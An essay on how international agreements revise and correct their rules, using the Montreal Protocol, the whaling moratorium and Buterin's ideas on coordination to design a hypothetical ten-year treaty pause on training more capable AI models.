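Members can avoid some departures by changing the rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with modest limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. They have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals under the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who helped create the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

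Members revise the limits in stages:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, as UNEP's *Article 6* requires.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the members meet.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The change normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it, and it binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

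The original rules, in UNEP's *Article 2*, also required the majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. In 1990 the members replaced this condition with a requirement for both a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members.

This procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. To control HFCs, governments had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Most revisions have also made the Montreal Protocol stricter, so it provides good evidence that governments can correct a rule that is too weak, but less evidence about whether they could relax one that is too strict. Members have mainly got relief through exemptions for essential uses, which expert committees review.

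Scientists can also check the members' reports by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had unexpectedly risen after 2012. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a similar gap between declared HFC-23 emissions and atmospheric measurements. Nobody could check an AI agreement this way, because training a model leaves no chemical trace, though large data centres use a lot of electricity.

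Money is now a problem for the Montreal Protocol. In November 2026 its members agreed to provide $695 million for developing countries over three years, down from $965 million for the previous three, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) describes ways to save money, including holding full meetings every two years instead of every year and having the panels report on progress every four years. Sending developing-country experts to panel meetings has used only 4–6% of the treaty's trust fund in recent years. Cutting this work would save little and could leave errors unnoticed for longer.

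### Critics and permitted exceptions

Even good panels can share a blind spot. In 2025 Danfoss and Midea, two manufacturers of cooling equipment, hosted meetings of the Montreal Protocol's refrigeration committee free of charge. This is a reason to have several panels with different hosts and funders, and to have each record its findings before seeing the others'. It doesn't show that the experts were biased, and manufacturers know things that outsiders don't.

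Critics inside an institution need protection too. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through a "Dissent Channel", with rules against reprisals. In 2017 about a thousand of them objected to President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary responded that they should get with the programme or go. Protecting critics from punishment doesn't oblige anyone to act on their objections, so an agreement should also require a published reply.

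Members can also learn from countries that do something different. The Montreal Protocol, for example, allows any member to adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires. Other members can then see whether stricter rules are practical, but they can't discover that a rule is too strict unless some country tries a looser one.

Exemptions for research are easy to abuse. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, governments could still issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan issued its own permits and killed about 3,600 minke whales in one Antarctic research programme before the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. An independent body would have been a better judge of whether the research required killing so many whales.

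### Who may combine with whom

A group of members might also take over an agreement and run it for their own benefit. In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that more coordination can do harm when only some people get it. He gives examples of groups that cooperate at the expense of everyone outside them, such as sellers who fix prices and lobbyists who bribe politicians.

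He illustrates the problem with three people who divide a sum of money by majority vote. If each starts with a third, A and B can vote to take half each. C can then offer A two-thirds and keep the rest, leaving B with nothing. B can win C over in the same way. Whatever the division, two of them can do better by cheating the other. A treaty has the same weakness if a bare majority can change its rules, because 51% of the members could exempt themselves. Requiring separate majorities among rich and poor countries, as the Montreal Protocol does, makes this harder.

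Buterin proposes making harmful coordination difficult and useful coordination easy. A secret ballot stops a briber from checking how someone voted, and a reward for whistleblowers gives each conspirator a reason to distrust the others. People should also be able to act together against a group that has taken control. When a hostile group tried to take over the blockchain Steem, Steem's users created a copy called Hive in which that group had no power.

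These methods have limits. Groups that disagree can each use their own copy of a piece of software, but they have to share one atmosphere. Secret ballots suit expert panels better than treaty votes, because citizens can't hold their governments to account for votes they can't see. And anyone with the power to decide which groups may combine could ban a meeting of critics by calling it a conspiracy.

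Buterin also thinks coordination among everybody would be ideal, though probably unachievable. He worries about harm to outsiders, whereas all forty skippers in the harbour are part of the agreement and suffer from the same mistake. Limits on who may coordinate therefore do more to stop a takeover than to correct a sincere error. They help with sincere errors mainly when they leave doubters free to organise and try something else.

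### A ten-year pause on the most capable AI

Suppose sixty countries, including the United States and China, agree not to train any AI model more capable than the best existing ones. They enforce this with a limit on computation, and people can keep using the models they already have. The pause lasts ten years. (All the rules and numbers in this example are invented.)

Before a global agreement takes effect, its members should write down what evidence would count against it, because later each side will be tempted to interpret the results in its own favour.

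| How the pause could be mistaken | Evidence that would show it | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can already control larger models | Their forecasts of how such models behave prove correct in supervised trials | Safety researchers and AI companies |
| The limit is in the wrong place | Models below it gain the dangerous abilities that members feared | Independent evaluators |
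| Nobody is using the time well | Safety research misses goals that members set at the start | Research funders |
| Waiting does too much harm | Good estimates show that larger models would have saved many lives | Doctors, patients and poorer countries |
| Enforcement has become abusive | Inspectors steal secrets or block harmless research | Inspectors' own staff and the researchers they visit |

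The evidence in the top row is the hardest to get, because the pause forbids the experiment that would provide it. Members could allow one site to train a model slightly above the limit, with inspectors from rival countries present. Several teams would first publish forecasts of what the model would do. Suppose members think there is a 50% chance that the teams' safety methods are sound. Suppose also that a forecast comes true 90% of the time if the methods are sound and 30% of the time if they are not. One correct forecast would raise the probability that the methods are sound to 75%, and three independent ones would raise it to 96%. But if all three teams' tests miss the same danger, the probability would stay close to 75%.

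A trial would be reasonable only if the members were confident that a failure would stay contained. Trials also can't settle every question. They can't show exactly how many patients a model that was never built would have cured, and people will disagree about how to weigh those patients against a small risk to everybody.

Getting a hearing should be easy. Any member government, expert panel, or group of ten researchers from at least three countries could demand one within six months. Company and inspectorate employees could testify without losing their jobs. Changing the rules should be harder, as in the table. The table is for an agreement with sixty members, ten of which are home to the leading AI developers.

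| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Allow one supervised trial | 31 of 60, plus two of the three expert panels | No trial takes place |
| End the pause early | 40 of 60, including 6 of the 10 countries with leading developers | The pause continues |
| Renew it after ten years, for up to five more | 31 of 60, including 6 of the 10 | The pause ends |

For the first ten years, 21 countries are enough to keep the pause going even if the other 39 think it is a mistake. After that, 30 countries, or just five of the ten with leading developers, can end it by refusing to renew. Members couldn't vote to make the pause indefinite, as the NPT's members did. The whaling moratorium shows why this matters. The commission agreed to reconsider it by 1990, but it had no expiry date and lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, so it is still in force. (Many people think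 it should be.)

### How defectors could use the safeguards

The pause's expiry date is a weakness. Suppose the pause is worth 1 a year to a country, and cheating would gain it 3 but end the pause for everyone. With ten years left, the country would give up 10 to gain 3. With two years left, it would give up only 2, so it would gain by cheating. An 80% chance of a five-year renewal adds 4 to the value of staying honest, which is enough to deter cheating until the last day. But if countries learn early that the renewal will fail, that deterrent disappears. This is a reason to hold the renewal vote late, although companies would then have little time to prepare for the result.

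A country could also stockpile chips legally during the pause and start racing on the day it ended. Raising the limit gradually after the pause would reduce the advantage of stockpiling. A country could gain a similar advantage by stockpiling before it left the agreement, so the agreement might require a year's notice and continued inspection of the country's largest data centres.

Supervised trials could become a cover for ordinary development, as research permits did for whaling. Companies that would profit from an early end to the agreement could also pay for many weak petitions, and published evidence about safety might help a secret project. The panels would need the power to reject repetitive petitions and to keep some technical details confidential, but officials could misuse both powers to suppress good evidence.

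Protecting whistleblowers helps against both mistakes in the agreement and cheating on it. An engineer who can safely report that one of the agreement's limits is pointless can also report that her company is secretly breaking that limit.

### What binds a cheat also binds an honest doubter

Penalties can deter an honest doubter more easily than a cheat. Suppose that proving the pause mistaken would be worth 2 to each of the sixty members, or 120 in total, and that secretly breaking it would be worth 10 to a cheat. A country that ran an experiment to prove the mistake would gain only its own 2, so a penalty of 5 for breaking the limit would deter it but not the cheat. A penalty of 11 would deter both.

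The agreement can treat a cheat differently from someone who has found a mistake in it, because the cheat needs secrecy and the other person wants people to see the evidence. Members could impose heavy penalties for secret violations and none for approved trials under inspection. For example, a skipper who doubted the harbour's size rule could apply to fish differently for a season with an inspector on board, without losing his berth.

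This would not help him if the other thirty-nine skippers were so sure of the rule that they refused every application. It also wouldn't help if his objection was that the rule ignored the deckhands, since no catch could prove him right. With AI, the members might believe the proposed trial could itself cause a catastrophe. They would then have good reason to refuse even an honest applicant, and if she was right about the pause, they would keep enforcing a mistake.
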